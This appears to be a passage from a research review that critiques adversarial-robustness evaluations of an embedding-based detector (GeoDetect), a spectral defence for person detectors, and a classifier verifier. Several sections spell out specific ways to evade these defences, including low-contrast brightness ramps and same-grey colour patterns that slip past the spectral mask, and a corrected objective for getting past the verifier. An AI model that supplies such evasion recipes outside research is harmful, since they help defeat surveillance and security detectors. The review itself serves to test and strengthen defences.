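Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that GeoDetect still reliably separates adversarial from clean images on all the models. On ALBEF and TCL, the neighbour distance does hardly better than guessing. On the transformer version of CLIP, the LID score usually rates adversarial images as more natural than clean ones. LID held up better on COCO, a second set of photographs, where its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.95.

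Even those better results may overstate the detector's robustness. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined representation of image and text on Flickr30k, LID's AUC rose from 0.74 against the ordinary version to 0.90 against the adaptive one. It rose in five of the twenty comparisons for LID. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so a detector is only as robust to such an attacker as it is to the stronger of the two attacks. The comparison is not exact, because the detector used smaller batches for ALBEF and TCL in the adaptive test, but a rise as large as the one for ALBEF suggests that the adaptive attack's extra term made it easier to detect.

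Several features of the set-up could explain the result. The attack used only one weight, 0.1, and ran for ten steps, which is very few. For the CLIP models, the attack estimated LID from 20 neighbours and the detector from 100, so they computed different quantities. The LID detector also combines estimates from several layers, while the attack as described targets the score of a single embedding. Kaya and colleagues had found that adversarial inputs made to match clean ones at one layer remain easy to distinguish at others.

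Using separate batches is fair if the defender draws a new batch for every query. But an informed attacker would then average the score over many batches of clean images, so that the attack doesn't depend on any one of them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe an attack on a single batch.

The GeoDetect paper also tested selective gradient steps, which need no weight, and reports that GeoDetect remained robust. It describes the results in its table of adaptive attacks the same way, so the description alone is weak evidence. That table gives no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, although the tables for ordinary attacks include a comparable figure. The closest outside evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers, where direct attacks on detectors with similar scores, based on density and Mahalanobis distance, worked very well.

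### The spectral defence: an attack that provably avoids the mask

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for systems that find people in images. The attacker prints a pattern on a card or on clothing so that the system overlooks the person carrying or wearing it. The defence blurs regions with unusually strong contrast before running the person detector.

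It measures contrast with a wavelet transform. At the first level, the transform takes each block of two by two pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and computes three differences:

(b + d − a − c)/2,  (c + d − a − b)/2,  (a + d − b − c)/2

The block's strength is the square root of the sum of their squares. The defence uses three levels, and the later levels repeat the calculation on coarser versions of the image. After smoothing, the defence marks a region if its strength at level i exceeds 2^(i−1) · θ, with θ set to 0.17 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

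The attacker has full access to the system and may print any pattern within a fixed area. Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks:

- The direct attack follows the gradient through the whole defended system.
- The loss attack adds a penalty, with a weight of 1, on the squares of all the wavelet differences.
- The range attack allows only brightness values between 0.415 and 0.585, a span of exactly θ.

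The table gives the average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more people and lower when it raises more false alarms. The second column shows the scores when the person detector is also adversarially trained, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack with a printed patch | Spectral defence alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Loss | 71.9 | 88.0 |
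| Range | 58.8 | 92.7 |

The range attack gives its pattern a span of θ, so the strength can never exceed the threshold at any level and the mask ignores the pattern, apart from possible effects at its edges. The attacker doesn't have to tune a penalty or pass a gradient through the yes-or-no decision to mark a region. Of the three attacks, it is the strongest against the spectral defence alone but the weakest once the person detector has adversarial training. This supports the researchers' argument that an attacker needs low contrast to avoid the mask and high contrast to beat the trained detector.

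They try to prove this argument, but they prove the converse of what they need. They show that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet strength of the change at level i is at most 2^i · ε, and they infer from this that a change with low wavelet strength must be small. A plain grey square pasted over a white shirt is a counterexample, since it considerably alters every pixel it covers but has no internal contrast. Adversarial training against changes of 8/255 therefore does not automatically cover everything that the mask misses.

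The range attack is also much stricter than the mask requires. A steady ramp in brightness that rises by g per pixel has strengths of g, 4g and 16g at the three levels, where the thresholds are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. The third level limits g to 0.0425, so a ramp can go from black to white in 24 pixels without being marked. A slowly varying pattern could therefore use the full range of brightness, about six times what the range attack allowed. The defence also converts the image to greyscale before measuring it, so a pattern of reds and greens with the same grey value would have no wavelet strength, however much the colours contrast.

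The other two attacks could in principle find such patterns, but each has a limitation. The direct attack gets a gradient through the blurring but none from the decision about where to blur. The loss attack penalises every wavelet difference, even those far below the threshold, so it gives up contrast that the detector would not have flagged. A better penalty would be zero below the threshold, like Carlini and Wagner's, and the attacker would search over its weight.

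Zhang and colleagues follow good practice by reporting the worst result of the three attacks and by attacking the rival defences adaptively too. Across two kinds of patch and two kinds of clothing, their combined system averaged 68.7, compared with 47.0 for the best rival. Its lowest score, 54.6, was against camouflage clothing, whose restricted colours limit contrast. Low-contrast patterns over a large area therefore seem the most promising basis for a stronger attack.

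### The verifier: a careful test with one term in doubt

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's evaluation comes closest to passing all the checks. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier and the verifier, and worked within an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 3.0. The L∞ attacks ran for 80 steps and the L2 attack for 160. Each test used 1,000 adversarial images that fooled the classifier, spread evenly over the target labels. The researchers checked that every image stayed within its budget. At least 96.4% of attempts fooled the classifier, which rules out a weak base attack. The researchers repeated the main tests with three random seeds and reported detection at 1% and 5% false positives alongside the AUC.

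Their claim is also modest enough to be plausible. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the L∞ attacks passed the verifier, 5.6% of natural images triggered it, and the classifier mislabelled 7%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 30%, and classifiers can already achieve much higher robust accuracy when the perturbation limit is half as large.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that their three L∞ procedures gave such similar results because the verifier has learned something common to L∞ attacks. The agreement is good evidence that the searches had finished, but weaker evidence that no better attack exists, because all three may have been optimizing the same flawed objective.

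The paper spells out an objective only for the attacks used in training. With r as the target label and y as the true one, the training attack minimises

loss(classifier, r) − loss(verifier, y) + 0.05 · G

where G is the term that makes the classifier's internal activations look natural. The second term pushes the verifier away from the true label. But the verifier accepts an image only if it gives enough probability to the classifier's label, which is a different condition. Suppose that the true label is "cat" and the target is "dog". If the attack convinces the verifier that the image shows a frog, the second term has done its job perfectly, and the verifier still flags the image.

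This objective is not consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' terms. An attacker who wants to pass the verifier should push both networks toward the same wrong label, replacing the second term with loss(verifier, r). If the test attacks kept the training term, the true bypass rate could be well above 57%. An attacker willing to accept any wrong label could also try all nine on each image and keep whichever passes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far have released their code, so an outside researcher could run both attacks with small changes.
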